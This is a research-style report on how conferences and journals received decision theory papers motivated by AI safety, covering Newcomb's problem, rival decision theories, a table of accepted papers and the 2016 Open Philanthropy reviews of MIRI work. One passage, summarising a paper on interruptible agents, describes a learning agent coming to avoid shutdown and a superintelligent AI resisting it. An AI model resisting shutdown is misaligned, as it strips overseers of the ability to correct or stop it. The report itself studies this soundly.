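# How Machine Learning and Game Theory Venues Received Decision Theory Papers Motivated by AI Safety

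## What safety-motivated decision theory is and how venues judge papers

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what its choice will bring about. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have long worked on it. Since the late 2000s, a small number of researchers have also taken it up because they worry about advanced AI and think that the way such a system makes choices will affect whether it is safe. Safety-motivated decision theory means decision theory done for this reason. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and from LessWrong, a web forum whose members often call themselves rationalists. Some of it stayed on the forum, and some went to conferences and journals in AI, game theory, economics and philosophy, where reviewers had to judge it against their own field's literature.

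### Newcomb's problem and the rival theories

Most of this work leans on one puzzle. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought it up. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and she has filled the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the transparent one behind. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, her past predictions were right 99% of the time. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The payoffs, in dollars, are these:

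| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that it pays 1,000 dollars more in either column, and the argument for one-boxing is that the people who do it nearly always get a million dollars.

The competing theories share a formula. The value of an act A is a sum over the possible states S of the world:

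EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

They differ in how they interpret "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains this difference for the two older theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) interprets it as ordinary conditional probability, the probability of S given that the agent did A. One-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, so its value is 0.99 × 1,000,000, or 990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000, or 11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box.

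Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes. The predictor has already acted, so the chance that the box is full is some number p whatever the agent does now. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Its defenders accept that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some concede that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, but hold that the act itself is still a mistake.

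Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both then at MIRI, proposed functional decision theory (FDT). It treats the agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function and asks what would follow if that function gave the output A. An accurate predictor has a working model of the function in her head, so if the output were different, her prediction would be too, just as two calculators far apart give the same answer to the same sum. The expected payoffs are again 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, so FDT recommends one box.

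FDT and EDT give different advice in the smoking lesion problem, an example from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Smoking is worth 1,000 and escaping cancer 1,000,000. Plain EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. Some refined versions of EDT recommend smoking, but they then two-box in Newcomb's problem. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking, since the lesion contains no model of the agent's decision.

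In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill explains that no non-causal correlations matter in CDT, all of them matter in EDT, and only those that run through the agent's algorithm matter in FDT. He rejects FDT, and describes a long-running split in which many in the rationality community take it very seriously and academic decision theorists do not. He objects in part that FDT doesn't define its central notion, which is what the world would be like if a fixed algorithm gave an output other than the one it actually gives. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as an open problem, while MacAskill thinks it turns the theory into a "promissory note". A reviewer scoring technical soundness would face the same missing definition.

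Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai set out in 2009, is closely related to FDT and also recommends taking one box. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) divides UDT into two ideas. The first, shared with FDT, is that all copies and models of an algorithm give the same output. The second is to choose a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, before taking any observation into account. The paper illustrates the second idea with a blackmailer who can perfectly predict an AI trading agent. He can release a virus that will cost each side at least $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he expects payment. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying because it loses less. An agent that had chosen the policy "never pay" would refuse, and the blackmailer, predicting this, would not release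 the virus.

### Why some AI safety researchers cared

People rarely face a reliable predictor of their choices, but a program can whenever someone else has its source code. Soares and Fallenstein based their case on this. In their example, two copies of an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other, and both defect and get 1 point each when cooperation would have given them 2. A system whose programmers can predict its choice with 90% accuracy already faces a Newcomblike problem, in which the outcome depends on a prediction of the choice as well as on the choice itself. They argued that a CDT agent would only partly repair this flaw. It would rewrite itself to do well against predictions made after the rewrite, but anyone who had taken its original code could still exploit it. Since a very capable system could meet situations that no test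 had covered, and a bad choice at a critical moment could be catastrophic, they wanted a theory of good decisions first. Later academic work keeps the premise but mostly leaves out the risk of catastrophe. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) starts from the observation that one can run several copies of an AI, erase its memory or inspect its code, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests language models with questions about exact copies and "Newcomb's Demon".

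### Forum words and academic words

Rationalist vocabulary means terms that LessWrong and related forums coined or popularised. The pairings below are approximate, and a few of the terms have no good academic equivalent.

| Forum term | Meaning | Nearest academic term |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal cooperation | Cooperating with an agent whose choice matches one's own, without any contact | Cooperation between psychological twins; Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality" |
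| Updateless | Choosing a policy before taking observations into account | Policy selection; ex ante choice of a strategy |
| Logical counterfactual | What would hold if an algorithm gave an output it does not give | Counterpossible, a conditional with an impossible premise |
| Subjunctive dependence | Two systems behave alike because they compute the same function | None settled; correlation through a common cause is the usual neighbour |
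| Timeless or logical decision theory | Theories, FDT among them, that choose the output of an algorithm | None exact; related proposals by David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn |
| Omega | The near-infallible predictor | The predictor, or Newcomb's demon |
| Unstable under reflection | Said of a theory that would advise its own replacement | Not self-recommending |
| Self-modification | An agent's rewriting of its own decision procedure | Binding precommitment |
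| FairBot | A program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will | A strategy in program games, also known as open-source game theory |
| Counterfactual blackmail | A threat made only because the victim would pay | Extortion under commitment |

The overlap is larger than a hostile reader might expect. Soares and Fallenstein took "not self-recommending" from Skyrms and the philosopher Christopher Meacham, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents FairBot to mathematicians as an example in open-source game theory, without any forum background. "Newcomblike" has also entered academic use. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and uses the word alongside the older academic term "ratifiable", which describes a policy whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows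 it.

Some terms mislead because both sides use them with different meanings. In philosophy, one standard version of CDT uses the probabilities of subjunctive conditionals, sentences of the form "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain", and reads them causally. A philosopher who reads "subjunctive dependence" in an FDT paper may well expect it to mean causal dependence, but Yudkowsky and Soares chose the phrase for something separate from causation.

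### How the venues review

In computer science, conferences play most of the role that journals play in other fields. Authors submit a full paper by a deadline, a few volunteers from the field review it, the authors usually get one chance to reply, and senior committee members decide whether to accept it. The five conferences that matter most for this report are AAAI (named after the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), IJCAI (International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence), NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), AAMAS (Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems), and the much smaller TARK (Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge).

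The reviewers are researchers, some of them still students. For 2027, AAMAS's *Reviewer Guidelines* require a doctorate in computer science or a related field, or at least a third year of doctoral study and three reviewed publications. Software does much of the work of matching papers to reviewers. AAAI compared the text of each submission with each reviewer's past papers and combined the result with the reviewers' own bids. Under such a system, a submission full of forum terms may resemble no reviewer's past papers and so go to people less familiar with its subject. This is a guess, not based on any measurement.

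AAAI, IJCAI, NeurIPS and AAMAS hide authors' names from reviewers. In a small community, reviewers may still guess who wrote a paper, because AAAI (2025) and AAMAS both allow authors to post a preprint beforehand, and a reviewer may recognise the argument. TARK's 2025 *Call for Papers* let authors keep their names on submissions. Its committee accepted 33 of 65 papers, with three expert reviews for each, according to the *Proceedings Twentieth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge* (2025). AAAI and IJCAI now review in two phases, and AAAI rejects papers that do badly in the first phase before their authors can respond.

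Reviewers score papers on much the same criteria everywhere. Under NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025), they rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 each, give an overall score from 1 to 6, and state their confidence. AAMAS's *Submission Instructions* for 2026 also include relevance to the conference and proper referencing of the state of the art. TARK strongly prefers topics that interest several disciplines, so it suits decision theory better than a machine learning conference does.

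A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with its own organisers and a lighter review. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) allow workshop submissions to contain ideas that are still in progress or only partly supported, but expect strong support in main-track papers. ToM4AI's *Call for Papers*, for an AAAI 2026 workshop on reasoning about other minds, left ten days between the last deadline and the decisions, while the main track took about three months. Workshops often publish no formal proceedings, so authors can present a paper at one and submit it to a main track afterwards. A list of acceptances that includes both can therefore count the same paper twice. AAMAS also has a result between full acceptance and rejection, a two-page extended abstract in place of the eight-page paper.

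At economics journals, an editor may reject a paper at once or send it to a few specialists, who write referee reports. A paper that survives usually goes through one or more rounds of revision. Journals differ on whether they hide authors' names from referees. To accommodate this system, TARK lets economists publish only a short abstract in its proceedings and link to the full working paper.

Few of these reviews are public. NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers in 2025 and let authors decide whether to release those of rejected papers. AAMAS promised to publish the reviews of accepted papers in 2026. AAAI sends its reviews to authors and does not appear to publish them, since AAMAS's *AAAI Track*, for papers AAAI had rejected, required authors to attach their AAAI reviews. IJCAI also sends reviews to authors for a response, TARK's proceedings don't include reviews, and journals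 keep theirs private. Outside NeurIPS and AAMAS, a review normally becomes public only when an author releases it. Public reviews therefore disproportionately cover accepted papers. These rules date from 2025 to 2027, so they don't establish which reviews survive from 2014 or 2018.

### The two questions

The first question is whether papers had to drop the vocabulary and framing of the forums to be accepted. A paper's framing is its motivation, examples and intended audience, as distinct from its results. The strict claim is that a given venue would have rejected a paper with its forum framing intact and accepted the same results without it. A single accepted main-track paper that kept the framing would refute this. It would not refute the weaker claim that the framing lowers a paper's chances, which has to be tested by comparing many papers.

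Nobody can submit the same paper twice to the same reviewers, so evidence of how framing affects reviews has to be indirect. The best evidence would be a paper that a venue rejected in forum language and later accepted with its theorems unchanged. A review that gives the wording or motive as a reason for a low score is also evidence, and is stronger if the other reviewers agreed. An accepted paper without the framing is weak evidence, because its authors may never have wanted it there. For example, the abstract by Bell and colleagues justifies the work by a gap in the reinforcement learning literature and does not mention safety, but one cannot tell from the abstract alone whether anything was left out to please reviewers. Framing can also be separate from vocabulary, as in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), which is openly motivated by AI agents but uses ordinary game-theoretic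 terms.

The second question is how reviewers judged novelty. The conferences' rules don't require an entirely new idea. In 2025, NeurIPS counted new insights and well-reasoned combinations of existing techniques, provided that the paper made clear how it differed from earlier work. Under its 2026 rules for theory papers, new ways of defining a problem also count, and useful new vocabulary can too, so an unfamiliar term is not a fault in itself. NeurIPS gives a paper of well-known results as an example of work that should receive the lowest overall score.

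Reviewers who say a paper lacks novelty are expected to support the claim with evidence. NeurIPS asked for references, AAAI wanted at least three citations from different authors when a reviewer complained about missing related work, and ICML, another large machine learning conference, offers as a model a comment that names the exact earlier algorithm. Readers can then check whether the earlier work contains the claimed result, contains something close under another name, or only shares a topic. For safety-motivated decision theory, the second case is the hard one to judge. Soares and Fallenstein credit Gauthier and Meacham with versions of policy selection, and Spohn with independently arriving at the idea of varying an algorithm's output. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly claim modest novelty for FDT, as a single rule that does systematically what others had seen was possible. Whether that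 is enough depends on how much a reviewer values a unifying rule over a new theorem.

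## Establishing which papers were submitted and what became of them

Conferences and journals do not publish lists of the papers they reject, so the record has to start from the papers that appeared and work backwards. The first step is to set a rule for which papers to include.

### A rule for what counts

This report includes a paper if its authors, or the organisation they wrote it for, documented a wish to avoid harm from advanced AI systems, including harm from AI systems that fail to cooperate with each other. The paper must also be about decision theory, meaning that it concerns which act, policy or program an agent should choose when theories of choice disagree, or when others can predict, copy or read the agent.

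The safety motive may be documented outside the paper. Otherwise, the record would omit papers whose authors had removed the safety framing to please reviewers, and those papers matter most for the question about framing. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) mentions Newcomb's problem but not AI risk in its abstract and introduction. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New Paper* (2014), refers readers to a history of the results called "Robust Cooperation: A Case Study in Friendly AI Research". "Friendly AI" was MIRI's early name for safe advanced AI. LaVictoire also told LessWrong readers that the longer version, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013.

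The rule defines safety motives broadly. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), for example, justify their work in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by saying that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code, and they don't mention catastrophe at that point. Requiring a mention of catastrophe would probably exclude most of the papers published since 2021.

Two borderline cases show how the rule works. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, appeared at the 2016 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) and easily meets the first condition. They ask how a human operator can stop a learning agent with a "big red button" without teaching it to avoid the button, and they cite the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. In their example, a robot earns more reward by carrying boxes in from outside than by sorting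 boxes indoors, but half the time it rains and someone has to switch the robot off and carry it inside. A robot that learns from these interruptions may come to prefer staying indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, already avoids this bias in the long run, and that a related algorithm, Sarsa, needs only a small change.

All of this is about what an algorithm learns. CDT and EDT agree about what the robot should do, and nobody is predicting its choice, so the paper fails the second condition. MIRI also separated this work from decision theory. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) classes the work as "error-tolerant agent designs", and *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, puts that subject and decision theory under separate headings. Leaving the paper out means losing a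 case in which a well-regarded conference accepted a paper that openly discussed superintelligence and linked to a post on an agent foundations forum. Its acceptance is evidence that safety framing alone doesn't get a paper rejected, though it doesn't show how reviewers treat decision theory.

Papers on imperfect recall are harder to classify. An agent has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew, so it may face the same choice several times without knowing which time it is. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies how hard it is to compute good strategies for such agents, and CDT and EDT are central to the problem. In evaluating a change of action, CDT holds the agent's choices on the other occasions fixed, while EDT assumes that those would change too. In one of the paper's games, the top payoff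 of 5 requires going left on one occasion and right on another. An agent that always takes a third option gets nothing. EDT gives it a reason to change, but CDT does not, because changing a single choice never earns the 5. The best strategy randomises evenly between left and right and earns 1.25 on average.

The paper's subject qualifies, but its motive is less clear. It gives five reasons why AI agents might have imperfect recall, starting with a technique for solving poker. The last is that someone may simulate an AI to check that it will behave in a trustworthy way later, and the real AI won't remember the simulation. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to several players and repeats this reason. The 2023 paper also acknowledges funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the donor-advised fund of Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI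 safety research. Funding is only a hint of motive, though, since one author also had a faculty award from JP Morgan and the paper isn't about banking.

Both papers count because their authors state a safety reason. An asterisk in the table below marks these and other papers for which the evidence of a safety motive is thin, such as an entry in a safety organisation's publication list.

### The accepted papers

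MIRI publishes a list of its papers with their venues, as does the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that works on conflict involving advanced AI, in its *Publications*. The main checks for computer science proceedings were three pages on Caspar Oesterheld, easily the most prolific author in this literature: *Caspar Oesterheld* in dblp, the field's standard bibliography; *Oesterheld, Caspar* in ML Anthology; and his page in rankdblp, which repackages dblp's data and runs to 2026. The record is therefore fullest for Oesterheld and his co-authors, and it may miss papers by people outside that group and the two organizations.

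No single publication list is reliable. dblp has no entry for *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), which appeared in a journal that Oesterheld's dblp page doesn't cover. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives no venue for a 2024 paper by Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld that dblp places at AAMAS. Titles also change. The preprint "Similarity-based Cooperation" became *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023), and *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) previously had "information revelation" in its title. A search for the old titles might wrongly suggest that neither paper was published.

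Each paper has one row, under the most selective venue it reached, so earlier workshop versions and later journal versions do not add to the count. For instance, *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) is the journal version of an AAMAS 2021 paper and shares its row. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* documents the work's origin in AI safety, reporting that Oesterheld proposed an early form of the idea while working at the center in 2016. The UAI 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein concerns agents that have to model each other, and MIRI's *Category*, the index of papers on its blog, describes the result as solving an open problem in game theory.

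"Main proceedings" means the main conference's volume, not a workshop's. At AAAI and IJCAI, that volume can include special tracks. The proceedings pages list the NeurIPS 2023 paper under the main track and the AAAI 2023 paper under the technical track. The two AAMAS papers are nine and ten pages long, so they are full papers, not two-page extended abstracts. Where the sources give an employer for only some authors, those authors' names follow it in brackets.

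| Year | Paper | Venue | Track | Authors' affiliations | Venue confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | LaVictoire and colleagues: program equilibrium via Löb's theorem | AAAI | Workshop | MIRI, UC Berkeley, Google, Quixey, Nilcons | MIRI |
| 2015 | Soares and Fallenstein: formalising counterpossible reasoning | AGI | Specialist conference | MIRI | MIRI |
| 2015 | Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano: reflective oracles | LORI | Specialist conference | MIRI (Fallenstein, Taylor) | MIRI |
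| 2016 | Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein: the grain of truth problem | UAI | Main proceedings | Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI | MIRI |
| 2018 | Oesterheld: robust program equilibrium | Theory and Decision | Journal | Center on Long-Term Risk | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| 2019 | Oesterheld: approval-directed agency and Newcomb-like problems | Synthese | Journal | Center on Long-Term Risk | dblp |
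| 2019 | Critch: a bounded Löb's theorem and robust cooperation | Journal of Symbolic Logic | Journal | MIRI | MIRI |
| 2020 | Levinstein and Soares: Cheating Death in Damascus | Journal of Philosophy | Journal | MIRI (Soares) | MIRI |
| 2020 | Oesterheld and Conitzer: extracting money from causal decision theorists | IJCAI | Workshop | Duke University | dblp |
| 2021 | MacAskill and others: the evidentialist's wager* | Journal of Philosophy | Journal | Oxford (MacAskill) | Center on Long-Term Risk |
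| 2021 | Oesterheld and Conitzer: safe Pareto improvements | AAMAS | Main proceedings | Duke University | dblp |
| 2021 | Bell and colleagues: Newcomblike reinforcement learning* | NeurIPS | Main proceedings | Duke University (Oesterheld) | ML Anthology |
| 2023 | DiGiovanni and Clifton: commitment games | AAAI | Main proceedings | Center on Long-Term Risk | AAAI's proceedings |
| 2023 | Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer: simulation of other players | IJCAI | Main proceedings | Carnegie Mellon (Oesterheld, Conitzer) | dblp |
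| 2023 | Tewolde and colleagues: single-player imperfect recall* | IJCAI | Main proceedings | Carnegie Mellon, Oxford | The paper's title page |
| 2023 | Oesterheld and colleagues: similarity-based cooperation | NeurIPS | Main proceedings | Carnegie Mellon (Oesterheld, Conitzer) | NeurIPS's proceedings |
| 2023 | Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer: bounded inductive rationality* | TARK | Specialist conference | Carnegie Mellon (Oesterheld, Conitzer) | dblp |
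| 2024 | Tewolde and colleagues: multi-player imperfect recall* | IJCAI | Main proceedings | Carnegie Mellon, Yale, Oxford, three companies | The paper's title page |
| 2024 | Sauerberg and Oesterheld: optimal commitments and transfers* | AAMAS | Main proceedings | Carnegie Mellon (Oesterheld) | dblp |
| 2025 | Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer: simulation-based program equilibria | AAAI | Main proceedings | Carnegie Mellon (Oesterheld, Conitzer) | ML Anthology |
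| 2026 | Sauerberg and Oesterheld: safe Pareto improvements by verifiable commitments | AAAI | Main proceedings | Not listed | rankdblp |

The last row involves an inference. rankdblp gives authors and venues but no titles, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists a 2025 paper on this subject by the same two people without a venue. The two listings are probably for the same paper. rankdblp also lists a TARK 2025 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, which is missing from the table because applying the rule requires a title.

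### From workshops to main tracks

| | 2013–2016 | 2017–2020 | 2021–2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialist conferences (AGI, LORI, TARK) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Main proceedings (AAAI, AAMAS, IJCAI, NeurIPS, UAI) | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Journals | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 4 | 5 | 12 | 21 |

Of the eleven papers in main proceedings, three appeared at IJCAI, three at AAAI, two at AAMAS, two at NeurIPS, and one at UAI. Ten of the eleven appeared in 2021 or later. Without the six asterisked papers, the overall total falls to 15 and the number in main proceedings since 2021 falls from ten to six, so the rise does not depend on the borderline cases.

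The authors changed between the earlier and later papers, so the later acceptances don't necessarily mean that reviewers warmed to the subject. Everything from 2013 to 2016 came from MIRI and its associates. Of the ten papers in main proceedings since 2021, Oesterheld co-wrote nine, and Vincent Conitzer, an established computer scientist who moved from Duke to Carnegie Mellon, co-wrote six. None of the ten is on MIRI's list, whose entries for 2024 and 2025 mostly concern AI governance. A new group succeeded at main tracks, which is little evidence about whether the old group would have done better with time.

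There are also fewer workshop papers than people usually assume. MIRI's list has six papers at AAAI workshops between 2014 and 2016, but five are about other safety problems, such as corrigibility (keeping an AI open to correction) and how to specify human values. Workshops often publish no proceedings, so the later papers may well have been presented at workshops that dblp didn't record. Only one paper in the table can be shown to have moved from a workshop to a more selective venue. According to MIRI's *Revisions*, "Cheating Death in Damascus" went from the Formal Epistemology Workshop in March 2017 to a version edited for the Journal of Philosophy in November 2019.

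### Economics venues

Very little of this work appeared in economics. The most likely venues were the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), where computer scientists and economists meet, and two journals, Games and Economic Behavior and Theory and Decision. Only Oesterheld's paper in Theory and Decision meets the rule. The lists from MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk and the three indexes of Oesterheld's work contain nothing at EC or in Games and Economic Behavior.

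Three papers presented elsewhere came close to qualifying but fail the subject condition, because they are about how to reward an adviser or how preferences evolve. Oesterheld and Conitzer had two of them at the 2020 Conference on Web and Internet Economics (WINE), one about contracts with experts and one about scoring rules, which reward accurate advice. One of these two takes up a single page of the proceedings. Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton presented the third, on the evolution of altruistic preferences, at the 2022 Learning, Evolution, and Games conference.

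The gap is odd because much of the literature starts from articles in Games and Economic Behavior. Moshe Tennenholtz published his paper on program equilibrium there in 2004, and Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the absentminded driver, the standard puzzle about imperfect recall, there in 1997. The simplest explanation is that the later authors were mostly computer scientists, whose careers depend on conferences, and rarely submitted to economics journals. There is no evidence that economics referees rejected their papers or would have accepted them. A search by these authors' names could also miss an economist working alone.

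### The missing rejections

Most reviews of rejected papers stay private unless the authors release them. Authors have little reason to publicise a rejection and usually submit the paper elsewhere. A paper accepted on its third submission looks the same in the proceedings as one accepted on its first.

The time between a preprint and its publication is one clue to whether a paper was rejected along the way. The preprint on similarity-based cooperation came out in November 2022 and the conference paper in December 2023, under a different title. That left time for a rejection, but also for the authors to rewrite the paper at their own pace. Andrew Critch's paper took almost four years to get from preprint to the Journal of Symbolic Logic, which proves little because logic journals can be slow. Short gaps are even less informative, because authors may wait for an acceptance before posting a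 preprint. The preprints of both IJCAI 2023 papers date from May 2023, after that conference had made its decisions, so the dates don't show whether either paper had been rejected before.

Some papers appear never to have reached a venue. Barasz and colleagues posted their long paper in January 2014 and revised it in April 2021, and MIRI still lists it only as a preprint. Only the shortened workshop version by LaVictoire and colleagues found a venue. MIRI also lists "Functional Decision Theory" (2017) only as a preprint, and Alex Altair's 2013 comparison of decision algorithms on Newcomblike problems only as a working paper. Six of the ten entries under "Decision theory" on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list have no venue there or in dblp. Two of the six are on subjects closely associated with the forums, Oesterheld's "Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making" (2017) and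 Johannes Treutlein's "Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds" (2023). By contrast, nine of the eleven preprints on Oesterheld's dblp page, which cover all his subjects, also have a published version. This pattern would be expected if venues disliked forum framing, but also if the authors wrote some papers for the forums and never submitted them.

Acknowledgements are of limited help. Tewolde and colleagues thank "the anonymous reviewers" in their 2023 paper without naming a venue, so they could mean IJCAI's reviewers, an earlier conference's, or both. Authors' comments on preprint pages tend to announce acceptances rather than rejections. Referees sometimes write publicly about a paper they turned down, which is better evidence than any of these clues, but it is available only when a referee chooses to speak.

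One accepted paper with forum framing refutes the strict claim that a venue would reject all such papers, however many rejections are hidden. Testing the weaker claim, that the framing lowers a paper's chances, requires data on rejections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that authors submitted 20 papers in forum language and 20 in academic language, and that reviewers accepted 10% of the forum-language papers and 40% of the academic ones. The proceedings would contain 2 papers in forum language and 8 in academic language. They would contain the same numbers if authors had submitted only 5 papers in forum language and 20 in academic language, and reviewers had accepted 40% of both kinds. The accepted papers alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a penalty for forum language from a difference in what authors chose to submit.

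### Acceptance rates

For the same reason, nobody can calculate an acceptance rate for safety-motivated decision theory and compare it with a venue's overall rate. TARK accepted about half of its submissions in 2025, and the big AI conferences usually accept 15% to 30%. At a rate of 25%, one would expect the ten papers in main proceedings since 2021 to have come from about 40 submissions, 30 of them unsuccessful. Far fewer rejections than that would mean that safety-motivated papers did better than average.

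Even that comparison is rough, because conferences count every submission and the table counts each paper once. If a paper has a 25% chance each time and its authors submit it up to four times, its chance of getting in somewhere is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Persistent authors with average papers could therefore publish most of their work. The authors could settle this by releasing their submission histories, including which version of each paper went to each venue.

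## Reading the 2016 expert reviews of three MIRI papers

One set of expert reviews of MIRI's work did become public, although no conference or journal had asked for them. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that counts risks from advanced AI among its main causes, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Its staff found the research hard to judge, so they asked outside academics and their own technical advisers to read some of it. The reviews are in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied to 24 passages one by one in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

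None of the three papers is about decision theory, so they don't belong in the earlier list of accepted papers, but MIRI regarded them as groundwork for it. "Inductive Coherence" (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) deal with logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to facts that follow from logic but that nobody has had time to work out, such as a distant digit of π. "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) deals with reflection, or how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

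Soares explained the link to decision theory with two copies of a program in a Prisoner's Dilemma. To work out what its twin will do, each copy has to assign probabilities to both of its own options, although a deterministic program can choose only one. He therefore thought that a theory of logical uncertainty had to come first. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted this and expected counterfactual reasoning to help with logical uncertainty but not the reverse. The reviews are therefore evidence of how academics read papers by the same people in the same years, but not of what experts thought of functional decision theory.

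### How Open Philanthropy ran the review

Open Philanthropy assessed five results from the previous 18 months: the three finished papers, a draft by Vadim Kosoy on "optimal predictors", and an unwritten result on logical induction, which MIRI presented in person and asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. Two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each written paper in detail. The external reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Each paper on logical uncertainty had two external reviews, but the HOL paper had only one because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone with the right background. Three of the four advisers agreed to let their reviews appear anonymously, so nine reviews of the three papers are public, five external and four internal.

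Open Philanthropy asked the external reviewers whether anyone else was working on similar problems, what the results added, whether the argument was sound, whether the paper built on the most important earlier work, and whether others could understand it. It also asked how hard the results would be to reproduce, in concrete terms such as how many months a graduate student would need. The advisers mainly judged relevance to AI safety: whether the paper addressed a real obstacle, how much it helped, and how promising it was compared with other safety research.

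These reviews differ from conference reviews in ways that matter for comparison. The reviewers knew the papers came from MIRI, gave no scores, and did not have to accept or reject them. Open Philanthropy also asked them to judge significance against MIRI's own goal of clarifying the standards for good reasoning "under deductive limitations", whereas a conference referee would ask whether the result interests the conference's audience.

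Open Philanthropy summed up the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy made the grant mostly for reasons other than the papers, including MIRI's early work in drawing attention to AI risk and doubts about its own assessment. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017), so grant size is a poor measure of what the 2016 reviewers thought.

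### Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL

HOL stands for higher-order logic, a formal language in which software can check mathematical proofs. One adviser described the model problem behind the paper as an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Before installing a new version of itself, the system should check a proof that the new version will never overwrite the file either. The new version must do the same for its successor, so the system has to rely on proofs checked by a system much like itself. This seems impossible because Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of any reasonable strength cannot prove its own consistency.

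Fallenstein and Kumar avoided the obstacle by dividing trust into layers. They used inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. They built a copy of HOL inside HOL and showed that if the inner copy proves a formula assuming n nested inaccessible cardinals, the formula is true in the outer system, provided that n + 1 of them exist. Each update uses up one layer, so a system that starts with n layers can approve n generations of successors. Their program produces the proofs of these trust statements automatically.

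As far as the external reviewer knew, nobody had previously built a general-purpose mechanised logic that supported reflective reasoning to any chosen depth. The reviewer noted that logicians already knew some layering was necessary, and that Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals for the same purpose in 2010, in a different proof system. The reviewer saw the link to self-updating software and the first working machinery in HOL as the new parts. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and that the authors had probably needed less than a year of combined work. The reviewer also found the paper "exceptionally well-written".

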